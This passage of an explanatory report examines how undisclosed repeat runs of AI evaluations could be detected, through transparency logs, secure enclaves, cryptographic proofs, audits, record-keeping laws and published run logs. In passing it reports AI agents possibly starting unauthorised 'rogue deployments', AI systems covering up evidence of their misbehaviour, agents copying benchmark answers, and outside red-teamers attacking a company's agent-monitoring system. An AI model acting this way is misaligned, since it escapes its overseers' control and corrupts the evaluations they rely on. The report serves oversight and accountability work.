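If an owner counts attempts but keeps the number to itself, as Chatbot Arena's operators did with private variants, readers are no better off. Even a published number is hard to check, because readers see only what the owner's website shows that day.

A transparency log would put the number of attempts on public record. Before sending any questions, the owner would log a start entry with the developer's legal name, the test and the attempt number. Afterwards it would log the score, or a salted hash of the score if the model was still secret. It would also give the developer an inclusion proof as a receipt. If the invented developer had taken its test this way, the log would show five starts alongside the published score of 87.

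Several groups could then check the owner:

- **The developer** knows which tests it took, so it can spot a false entry in its name.
- **Rivals** can count one another's attempts and complain if a competitor gets more than the rules allow. ImageNet's competitors might have noticed dozens of little-known accounts submitting at once.
- **Readers** can compare the number on the leaderboard with the number in the log, and the owner can't reduce the logged number later.

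The log still can't prove that the owner recorded every attempt, since an owner could run the test for a favoured client and log nothing. But the developer now needs the owner's help to hide a run, and the owner usually has less to gain from a high score than the developer does. If the owner tests the model through the developer's paid service, they would also have to hide the owner's bill and the developer's list of requests. ARC Prize allows up to $10,000 for a run, so its accounts could expose a test missing from the log.

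## Can secure hardware or cryptographic proofs account for every run?

A benchmark owner that counts attempts can omit one for a favoured client, and readers have to trust that it didn't. They can rely less on trust if a processor signs a statement of what it ran, or if a mathematical proof shows that a calculation is correct.

### What the processor signs

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a sealed area of a processor that even the machine's owner cannot read or alter while it runs. Phones use enclaves to guard fingerprints, and cloud companies rent them to customers who don't want the cloud company to see their data. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains that the manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a private signing key from them. The manufacturer publishes certificates for the matching public keys, so anyone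 can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. Each time an enclave starts, the chip makes a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory.

An attestation is a statement, signed with the chip's key, of which code the enclave ran and what it output. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure for a public program f that takes a public input x and a secret input s and returns r = f(x, s). In an evaluation, f could be the harness, x the settings, s the model's weights and r the score.

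1. As the chip loads f, it calculates a hash of the program, called the measurement m.
2. The program runs, then hashes its input and result together to get d = H(x, r).
3. The chip signs m and d.
4. A reader checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate. She hashes her own copy of f and compares it with m, then hashes x and r and compares them with d.

If everything matches, she knows that this program turned this input into this result, without having seen s. Jin and colleagues tried to cheat their own system by changing a line of the program, a byte of the attestation or the result, and the checks caught all 210 attempts.

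The reader can use the measurement only if she can compute it herself. Trask and colleagues therefore want every program in an enclave to have a reproducible build, meaning that anyone who compiles the public source code gets the same file and therefore the same hash. They also have the reader send a random number for the chip to include in the signed statement, so that nobody can pass off an old attestation as a new one. Intel and AMD keep the lowest layer of their chips' software closed-source, so she has to trust the manufacturer for that layer.

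### A benchmark inside an enclave

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a way to test a model when the developer won't share the weights and the auditor won't share the questions. It works like this:

1. An enclave starts from public software and makes a new pair of keys. It publishes an attestation that covers the software and the public key.
2. The developer and the auditor each check the attestation and encrypt their files so that only this enclave can open them. The developer sends the model's weights, and the auditor sends the test code and the questions.
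3. The enclave decrypts the files, hashes them and runs the test in a sandbox, which stops the test code and the model from interfering with the rest of the software.
4. The enclave publishes the score in a transparency log, with an attestation that ties it to the hashes of the model and the test. Then it shuts down.

The paper's pseudocode leaves the score out of the signed data. This looks like a slip, because the text says the attestation covers the score, but an implementation that followed the pseudocode exactly would let whoever relayed the message change the score.

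A customer can later use the model inside another enclave, which starts only if the model's hash matches the one in the log. This check would catch a developer swapping versions between the test and the release. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, warn that a developer may be tempted to do this because the version that does best in an audit may not sell best.

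Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which have no access to a GPU, the kind of chip that normally runs language models. They used Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, and compressed its weights to 4 bits each to save memory. They gave it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU, which tests general knowledge; XSum, which tests summarization; and ToxicChat, which contains toxic messages and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. For comparison, they ran the same compressed model on two ordinary computers and the uncompressed model on a GPU.

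| | Enclave | Ordinary computer, same number of cores | Ordinary computer, same hourly price | GPU, uncompressed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| XSum similarity to reference summaries | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Toxic answers on ToxicChat | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

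The enclave cost 2.2 times as much per token as an ordinary computer with the same number of cores and, by the prices in the paper's table, about 48 times as much as a GPU. The paper says the enclave cost 21.7 times as much as the GPU, but that figure matches the ordinary computer's cost relative to the GPU. An evaluation that needs 10 million tokens would take two months at the enclave's speed and 14 hours at the GPU's.

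Most of this overhead comes from running a language model without a GPU. NVIDIA now sells GPUs that work with enclaves, and Schnabl and colleagues guess that a system built on them could cost as little as five times the normal price. Trask and colleagues cite NVIDIA's own, much lower figure of less than 5% extra computing.

### A test that neither side could see

In August 2026 Google let outsiders test one of its models in an enclave with such a GPU. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, call it the first evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class model in which the developer couldn't see the questions and the evaluator couldn't see the weights. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes two such tests, both on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on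 auditing AI companies, ran one with unused prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark by the industry group MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran the other with its own prompts, meant to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore. OpenMined, also a nonprofit, supplied the software, which collected both sides' files and ran nothing without approval from both.

Each side also had code it might not want to show the other. The design lets a developer hide part of its code if the enclave can verify that the hidden part uses only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out. The evaluator can then approve the code without seeing all of it.

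The pilot only partly followed this design. Rewriting Gemini's software to use only open-source functions would have taken too much work, so AVERI accepted some code that nobody outside Google could inspect. Outsiders could not reproduce the build of the enclave's operating system either. Google's services signed and checked the attestation, and the enclave ran in Google's cloud. An enclave is meant to protect its users from the machine's owner, but AVERI had to trust Google for part of the check.

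The partners published the method but no safety score. According to MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI alone decrypted and graded the answers in its test, then gave Google a confidential report. Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review now delay such tests more than the computing does.

The pilot's main advance on unreported runs is that Google never had the prompts, so it could not practise on them in private, as a developer could after an ARC Prize test. But outsiders still can't tell how many times the evaluators ran the test, because the published method doesn't include a public log of runs.

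### Proofs without special hardware

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the secret information behind it. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zk-SNARKs* (South et al., 2024) applies zk-SNARKs, which are short zero-knowledge proofs that anyone can check quickly, to evaluations. The invented developer might prove the statement "I know a set of weights with this hash, and on these 100 questions, with this seed and scoring rule, they score 87."

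To make the proof, the developer's computer records every step of the calculation. Many systems turn this record into polynomials (such as 3x² + 5x + 1), constructed so that two of them are identical only if every step is correct. Two different polynomials of degree d are equal at no more than d points. If the checker compares them at one random point out of about 10⁷⁶, she is almost certain to catch a false record, even if d is 10¹⁵. Random values added to the record keep the weights secret.

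A cryptographic proof doesn't require the reader to trust any chip manufacturer, but the developer needs an enormous amount of computing to produce it. Schnabl and colleagues describe the approach of South and colleagues as "orders of magnitude slower" than their own, and in 2026 Jin and colleagues still called such proofs prohibitive. If a proof took a thousand times as long as the run itself, a one-hour evaluation would need about six weeks.

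### Five runs, five valid proofs

Suppose the invented developer runs its test in an enclave with five seeds. It gets five genuine attestations, shows its customers the one for 87 and deletes the rest. An attestation shows that a run with this result took place, but not whether there were other runs. Zero-knowledge proofs have the same limit. Repeating a calculation with the same model, questions, prompt and seed gives the same result, but the developer can change the seed or prompt as often as it likes and prove only the best result. If a public random number set the seed, the developer could still change the prompt.

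In the prototype's tests, the same compressed model scored 51.4%, 52.6% and 48.6% on MMLU on three machines, a difference Schnabl and colleagues attribute to randomness in how the model picks words. Had all three machines been enclaves, each score would have come with an equally valid attestation, and a developer could have reported only the highest. The researchers also chose their settings "through local experimentation", and the attestation does not record the settings they tried first. This is harmless in a paper meant only to show that the system works, but a developer could experiment with settings in the same way to raise a score.

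In Attestable Audits, the enclave publishes its score to the log itself, but this doesn't guarantee that every run is logged. A Nitro enclave can reach the network only through its host machine. A developer that controls the host could read the score on its way out and never pass it on, because the protocol doesn't wait for the log to reply.

Each enclave also starts with blank memory and no stored files. Schnabl and colleagues designed it this way to keep one user's prompts from leaking to the next, but it means an enclave on its fifth run has no record of the previous four.

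### An enclave that numbers its runs

An enclave could count runs if its program refused to start a test until the log had recorded the attempt. Neither Attestable Audits nor the Google pilot works this way, but the parts exist. Suppose each developer has a log for each test that contains nothing but starts. The program would then do the following:

1. It makes a start entry from the hashes of the model, the test and the rest of the configuration, and adds a new random number.
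2. It sends the entry to the log and waits for an inclusion proof and a tree head that enough witnesses have countersigned. If they don't arrive, it stops.
3. It takes the entry's position in the log as the run number. If the log already has four starts, this is run 5.
4. It runs the test and keeps the answers and the score sealed.
5. It logs the score under the run number, waits for proof again, and only then releases the score to the developer, with the run number in the attestation.

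The developer can still switch off the machine halfway through, but the score is lost and the log, where the start is already public, shows an unfinished run. The developer may learn something from how long the test takes. For example, a model that refuses harmful requests in a few words finishes quickly, so a long run may be a bad sign. If the developer's fourth run scored 87, the attestation would include "run 4", and a reader could correct for the score being the best of at least four without searching the log.

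If the enclave kept the count itself, the program would have to save it on the developer's disk before shutting down. Encryption would stop the developer from editing the file, but not from replacing it with last week's copy, which would set the count back. Schnabl and colleagues list such rollbacks among the attacks that someone who controls the machine could try, and their published protocols omit protection against replayed messages. Some computers have hardware counters that can only go up, but a developer could run the evaluation once on each of five machines, and each counter could read 1.

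Keeping the count in the log solves both problems. Two enclaves started at the same moment get different positions, and nobody can lower the count without breaking a consistency proof. The random number in the entry guarantees that the tree head is new, because an older tree head couldn't cover an entry the program just made. The witnesses' signatures stop the log's operator from showing the enclave a private copy of the log.

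The design still depends on the enclave being secure. Researchers have broken into enclaves by observing traces of their activity, sending them malicious interrupts and giving the processor false information about where data sits in memory. If a developer extracted a chip's signing key, it could attest to runs that never happened. Attestations include the version of the chip's software, so readers can reject those from versions with known flaws. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating a test on several manufacturers' hardware so that each reader can choose which manufacturer to trust. However, a flaw in any one manufacturer's hardware could then leak the model or the questions.

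### Copies outside the enclave

If the hardware and the witnesses are sound, the log contains every run made inside an enclave. For it to contain every run of the test, no runs can take place anywhere else. A run needs both a model and a set of questions, so the developer can run the test in private only if it has copies of both.

| Questions | Model | Does the log contain every run? |
|---|---|---|
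| Only in enclaves | The developer has a copy | Yes |
| Public, or written by the developer | Only in enclaves | Yes |
| Public, or written by the developer | The developer has a copy | No |

The pilot nearly fits the first row, because the evaluators had the prompts and Google didn't. The evaluators could have run the prompts on another model outside the enclave, but they had no copy of Gemini. A benchmark owner that gave its questions only to enclaves running the counting program could let readers verify the number of runs.

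The second row would cover public benchmarks too, but the developer would have to train the model in enclaves and never let the weights out. This isn't practical yet for the largest models. A model with a trillion parameters takes up a terabyte even at one byte per parameter, so it would need at least 13 of the 80-gigabyte GPUs, and the pilot used only one. Schnabl and colleagues wrote in 2025 that this kind of hardware did not support several GPUs at once, and Trask and colleagues describe large protected clusters as the next step. Engineers would also have to do their daily work with the weights, such as fixing faults and comparing checkpoints, through enclaves.

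A less demanding arrangement puts only the harness in the enclave. Jin and colleagues did something similar with an AI agent that called OpenAI's GPT-5.1 over the internet, and the agent responded 25% to 38% more slowly than without the enclave. The attestation covers only the program that sent the requests, so a reader has to trust the company serving the model about which model replied. If that company is the developer, it can answer an official test with any model it likes.

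Most evaluations fit the last row of the table because the developer has both the model and the questions. Two other ideas address runs that no enclave has counted.

### Commitments at fixed intervals

A developer could keep a private log of everything its computers do and publish a commitment to the log's current state at fixed intervals, even if nothing had been added. Each commitment would be a hash of the log's root and a new random salt, so it would look different every time and would not reveal the log's size or whether it had grown. The fixed timing would also hide bursts of testing and the hours when staff were at work.

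One version of the idea makes a commitment every 50 milliseconds, or 1.7 million a day. At 32 bytes each, a day's commitments would take up only about 55 MB. One commitment a minute would be enough for evaluations.

Suppose the developer's software records all five runs in March, and an auditor asks to see the private log in June. The developer can't remove the four unpublished runs or add backdated entries, because the log would no longer match the commitments from March. If the software records each run when it starts, the run is in the log before anyone knows its score, so someone who wanted to hide a bad result would have to plan it before the run.

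A developer that did plan ahead could run evaluations on a machine that doesn't write to the log, and every commitment would still be valid. Readers also can't tell from the commitments how many runs there were. In principle, the developer could add a zero-knowledge proof that the private log contains exactly one run of a given test. This should take far less computation than proving the evaluation itself, because it involves hashing and counting records instead of running a language model. But the proof would count only the runs that the software recorded.

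### Accounting for all the computing

The other idea is to make the developer account for every hour of use on every chip. An evaluation needs processor time, so a hidden run would show up as unexplained use. The difficulty is that an evaluation takes very little processor time.

A test of 500 tasks that uses 20,000 tokens for each would use 10 million in total. If the developer processes a trillion tokens a day for its customers and its own staff, the test would use one 100,000th of that, or less than a second's worth of the day's work. If the accounts were accurate to within 1%, the developer could hide a thousand such tests every day. The invented developer's 100 questions, at 1,000 tokens each, would need a hundredth as much computing as one of these tests. At the speed and price that Schnabl and colleagues measured for a small model, 10 million tokens would occupy one GPU for 14 hours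 and cost $12.

Governments already use computing as a measure, but only for training. Ansari (2026) notes in *Beyond Training* that the EU's AI Act presumes a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and that the rule does not cover computing after training. A model with a trillion parameters needs very roughly two trillion operations per token, so the 10-million-token test would take about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations, a 500,000th of the EU's threshold. An inspector could hardly miss a training run at that threshold, but an evaluation of this size would be too small to show up in a rounded total.

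Inspectors would therefore have to look at what each job did, not just how long it took. But an evaluation consists of prompts and answers, like any other use of a model, and an employee could send the questions from an ordinary customer account. To find them, inspectors would have to search customers' conversations, and Ansari points out that monitoring individual requests raises greater privacy problems than monitoring training runs. Inspectors would also need to cover machines the developer rents or borrows. Even a laptop can hold the prototype's compressed model, which takes up about 4 GB.

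Ansari's September 2026 review rates twenty ways of monitoring, verifying or controlling AI systems after training. Fifteen of them rely on technology that a major provider already uses commercially. The ratings cover only whether the technology is available, not whether it would work as oversight. Ansari finds that the methods are ready only if the company running the model cooperates and its users have low or medium capabilities, and that none of the twenty would be adequate against a state with advanced capabilities that ran the model itself. A second rater checked seven of the ratings, agreed with five, and put the other two, both verification methods, one step further from ready. A developer that wants to hide its bad runs is not cooperating, so the confidential GPUs that anyone can rent today would do much more to help an honest developer prove its count than to expose a dishonest one.

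## Can auditors and record-keeping laws find the unlogged runs?

A developer that ran its test five times and logged only the run that scored 87 left traces of the other four inside the company. An auditor with access to the company's records could compare them with the public log.

| Trace | Who holds it | How a developer could avoid leaving it |
|---|---|---|
| An entry in the job scheduler, the software that queues work for the company's computers | The developer | Run the test on a machine outside the cluster |
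| Saved answers and scores | The developer | Delete them |
| A record of which jobs opened the file of questions | The developer | Use a renamed copy of the file |
| A cloud provider's bill | The provider and the developer | No need, since a $12 run disappears in a large bill |
| Messages about the scores | The developer | Discuss them in person |
| What the staff remember | The staff | Involve as few people as possible |

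Hiding a run from all of these takes planning. A team that picked its favourite of five results without thinking of it as cheating would probably have left most of the traces.

### Comparing the job records with the log

Financial auditors check accounts in two directions. They pick entries in the accounts and look for the invoices behind them, which exposes invented entries, and they pick invoices and look for them in the accounts, which exposes missing ones. An auditor of evaluations could start from the log and look for the job behind each entry, to catch invented scores. To catch unlogged runs, she would start from the jobs:

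1. She copies the list of jobs straight from the scheduler, not from a summary by the evaluation team.
2. She compares the total processor time on the list with the cloud provider's bill, to check that no large block of work is missing.
3. A public randomness beacon picks jobs from the list, so that the company can't steer her choice.
4. She opens each job, decides whether it was a run that the log should cover, and looks for it there.
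5. She asks the company to explain every run she can't find.

Suppose the developer's cluster ran 10,000 jobs in March, including the four unlogged runs. A random sample of 100 jobs has only a 4% chance of including any of them, and the auditor would have to open about 5,300 jobs for a 95% chance. But if the auditor can see from access records that only 200 jobs opened the file of questions, a sample of 100 of those would catch at least one of the four about 94% of the time. Software could compare all 200 with the log. Knowing which jobs used the test therefore helps the auditor more than opening more jobs.

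Sampling is better evidence about a company's habits than about a particular score. If the auditor checks 300 random runs and finds them all in the log, she can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of the company's runs are missing. If the company makes 10,000 runs, about 100 could still be unlogged. To vouch for the score of 87, she would have to examine every job that used that model and that test.

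### Four levels of audit

An auditor needs deep access to find unlogged runs. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes four levels of audit, and at each higher level the auditor relies less on the company's word. Not all of the paper's 48 authors endorse every claim. Brundage works at AVERI, the nonprofit that tested Gemini in Google's enclave pilot. AVERI has an interest in companies accepting more audits.

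| Level | Length | Access that bears on hidden runs | What the auditor could find | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | Use of the model, some internal documents and the company's written statements | Glaring gaps, but no deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2 | Months | Samples of test logs, records of how the company allocated its computing, and staff interviews | Cherry-picked evaluation results, but not sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
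| 3 | Years | Detailed logs, continuous monitoring and internal messages about safety | Most concealment, and large undisclosed training runs | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs on all systems, hardware attestation and unannounced inspections | Even fairly small hidden jobs | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues place the detection of cherry-picking at level 2 but the detection of small hidden jobs at level 4. These placements are consistent if they concern different developers. A level 2 auditor can ask for samples of a developer's ordinary records and re-run some of the evaluations, so she could catch a developer that left its four unreported runs in those records. She would miss a developer that made the four runs on a machine nobody told her about.

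The paper recommended level 1 for all leading developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. It projected that level 2 would become practical by mid-2026 if companies invested in it, and that level 4 might be possible by late 2027 at the earliest. Until level 4 is possible, auditors have to assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them.

They also want auditors to draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors do. If the scheduler's records for March had disappeared, the auditor would count that against the company instead of reporting only that she had found no problem in April.

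### Outsiders inside the companies

In September 2026 the companies began to promise more access. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, and he committed Anthropic to doing this. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The Associated Press described it as an agreement for the companies to police themselves, and nobody can enforce it in court.

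An embedded evaluator could make the comparison with the job records if her terms let her see them. The work that outsiders have published since then had other aims. METR's *Updates* page lists reviews, dated 20 October and 5 November, of two sections of a risk report by Anthropic. It also describes how one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, a safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents and found several new weaknesses. METR had already done similar work at Anthropic in March, so the pledges may not have prompted the work at OpenAI. It is still good evidence that a company can let outsiders work with sensitive internal systems for weeks.

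METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which drew on non-public information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, gives a reason to doubt the companies' own records. It concluded that AI agents working inside the companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments" (agents running without permission), though not ones that would be hard to shut down. If an agent could use some of a company's computing unnoticed, an employee with the right passwords could probably hide an hour-long evaluation. METR also warned in October that AI systems may cover up evidence of their misbehaviour, and it wants companies to protect their monitoring tools as carefully as their security systems. The scheduler's records would need the same protection if an auditor relied on them.

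### What the law requires developers to keep

New York came close to requiring the records an auditor would want. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, required large developers to record the specific tests and results behind their safety assessments in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the procedure, and to keep these records for as long as the model was in use, plus five years.

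An amending bill from the New York State Senate (2026) removed that duty by repealing the whole article and replacing it. The state adopted the bill on 27 March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* page. From 1 January 2027, developers with revenue above $500 million must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how involved outside evaluators were. They must keep unpublished material for five years only if they redacted it from a published document.

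California had already chosen to require summaries. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains that SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires the most advanced developers to share their assessments of catastrophic risk and to publish transparency reports and safety frameworks, which are their own written procedures for judging and reducing such risks. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that New York's amendments brought its law closer to California's.

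The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies sign voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act, calls for more records. For ten years after a model's release, signatories are expected to keep detailed descriptions and results of the evaluations they carry out under the code's safety chapter.

| Text | What the developer must keep or disclose | Which tests it covers |
|---|---|---|
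| RAISE Act, 2025 version | Test details and results, for as long as the model is in use plus five years | Those it used in required safety assessments |
| RAISE Act, as amended | Published summaries of assessments and results | Those it made under its own safety framework |
| California's SB 53 | Published summaries of assessments and results | Those it made under its own safety framework |
| EU Code of Practice | Detailed descriptions and results, for ten years | Those it made under the code |

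None of these texts requires a developer to record every run. Even the 2025 version of the RAISE Act covered only tests "used in" an assessment. A developer could have made five runs, based its assessment on one, and argued that the law did not cover the other four. Two California bills introduced in 2025 dealt with auditors instead, and neither, as introduced, required a record of all runs. AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors, and SB 813 proposed state-approved private bodies to certify developers.

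The amended RAISE Act has three features that could still help with unlogged runs:

- **A developer can make its own promise enforceable.** The state can fine a large developer that doesn't follow its published framework. If the framework promised to log every run of certain safety tests, leaving one out would break the law. The developer could withdraw the promise, but it would have to publish the change and its reasons within 30 days.
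- **The state can ask for more.** The office that administers the act may consider additional reporting requirements, and it could use this power to ask for the number of runs behind each published result.
- **Developers must list their names.** Each large developer has to register every name under which it does business. A log could use the list to group entries by company, which would make it harder to spread five runs over five names.

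These provisions all concern catastrophic risk. They don't prohibit a developer from publishing only the best of five scores on a coding benchmark for customers, though general laws against deceptive advertising may apply.

### Penalties for false statements

Suppose a model complies with 22% of harmful requests on average, but its developer accurately reports only the one run in which it complied with 18%.

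The 2025 version of the RAISE Act barred developers from knowingly making misleading "statements or omissions" in the documents it required. The amended act bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it no longer mentions omissions and excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. New York's attorney general could argue that the 18% figure is misleading because the developer left out the other runs. Unless it had signed a statement of completeness, the developer could reply that it never claimed to have run the test only once.

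The maximum fine also fell, from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. For a company with more than $500 million in annual revenue, $1 million is less than 0.2% of that revenue. Only the attorney general can bring a case. California also relies on its attorney general to seek civil penalties, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025).

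The EU's AI Act is stricter about omissions. The European Commission can fine the maker of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is more, for giving "incorrect, incomplete or misleading" information in reply to a formal request. If the Commission asked how many times a company had run a safety test, an answer that left out four runs would be incomplete. But the Commission would have to ask the question, and someone would have to discover that the answer was wrong.

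### Whistleblowers

An employee who made the four unlogged runs, or saw the scores in a message, knows about them without any audit. SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. Developers may not punish them for telling the authorities or their managers about a breach of the act or a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. An engineer who tests models for bioweapons knowledge would probably qualify, but one who runs coding benchmarks for the marketing department probably wouldn't. New York's amended act has no whistleblower clause, though it leaves other laws in place.

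Whistleblower protection is of little use if employees see nothing to report. An employee who sees five jobs and one published score may assume that the other four were tests of the harness. If every run of a finished model had to be logged, employees could recognise a missing run as a clear breach. For their highest level of audit, Brundage and colleagues propose bounties for people who disclose computing that the company hasn't accounted for. A bounty might persuade an employee who would otherwise stay quiet, but it might also attract false reports, which the auditor could check against the job records.

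### Evaluators who can't publish freely

An auditor who finds the four runs helps readers only if she is allowed to tell them what she found. OpenAI's staff had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol, and approval requirements like this are common. Brundage and colleagues report that companies usually grant deeper access through individually negotiated contracts that the public rarely sees, and that the developer can influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. Some companies don't even name the evaluators they used.

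Reports on evaluations rarely explain these arrangements. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 reports on advanced models, published from 2023 to early 2025, on how fully they described the circumstances of the evaluation. Thirteen gave no information about the evaluators' access or resources, and 17 gave none about how the evaluators were chosen and paid. Many of the 20 were developers' reports on their own models, where it is obvious how the evaluators were chosen and paid, so the figures describe reporting in general better than they describe outside audits.

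Evaluators also need the developers' goodwill. According to its *Featured Research* page, METR has received access and tokens for its work from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. An evaluator that embarrasses a company may lose that access. This may be improving, since METR thanked the four companies in its risk report for more editorial independence than it had in earlier work with developers.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to publish their terms and want companies to stop choosing and paying their own auditors. They cite Enron, the energy company that collapsed in an accounting scandal, as a warning about auditors who depend on a few large clients. For confidential findings, they suggest that the company's board, and sometimes regulators, receive the full report, while the company publishes a summary that the auditor confirms is fair. For unlogged runs, that summary could be as short as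 "We found five runs of this test and one log entry." This reveals no trade secret, and a contract could guarantee in advance that the auditor may publish the two numbers.

### Publishing full run logs

Developers could also let outsiders examine run logs. A run log is the complete record of one run, with the instructions, everything the model wrote or did, and the grading. It is much longer than an entry in a transparency log.

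Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues argue in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) that a pass or a fail can't be trusted until someone has read the log of how the agent got there. Agents have found the answers to security challenges in online blogs and copied software fixes from a project's later history. Test errors can also make a model look worse than it is, and a scoring bug led METR to underestimate one Claude model by 16%. On a benchmark of airline customer service, they found that faulty and ambiguous tasks had understated by nearly 50% how often leading agents succeeded five times out of five. They also say that reading logs costs far less than running more evaluations. Several public leaderboards, including SWE-bench's, already release logs with their scores.

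Publishing a run's log makes its score harder to invent, because a developer would have to fake thousands of consistent steps. The log also gives an auditor details, such as start times and file names, to match with the scheduler's records. Like a published score, though, one log doesn't show how many other runs there were. If a developer had to publish the logs of all its runs, readers could calculate the average score themselves.

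There are good reasons not to publish everything. ISED advises evaluators to withhold hazardous material, such as questions about making weapons, and successful methods of getting around a model's safeguards, which would serve as instructions for misuse. Published questions can also end up in the training data of later models and spoil the test. Developers have commercial objections too, because long transcripts reveal how their systems work and rivals can train models on them. Logs given to an outsider could still be stolen. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and had later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

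Under ISED's approach, the public would get a description of the test and its results, while governments and other trusted bodies could see the sensitive parts. Similarly, signatories to the EU's code send the Commission's AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the office asks.

A transparency log would make this arrangement harder to abuse. The developer would add a salted hash of each run log to the public log as soon as the run ended, and keep the run log private. Months later, an auditor could pick entries at random and ask to read the matching run logs. The hash would reveal whether a run log had been changed or replaced, and if the developer claimed to have lost one, the public log would still show an entry that the developer couldn't explain. To find the four runs that never had an entry, the auditor would still need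 the scheduler's records or an employee willing to talk.
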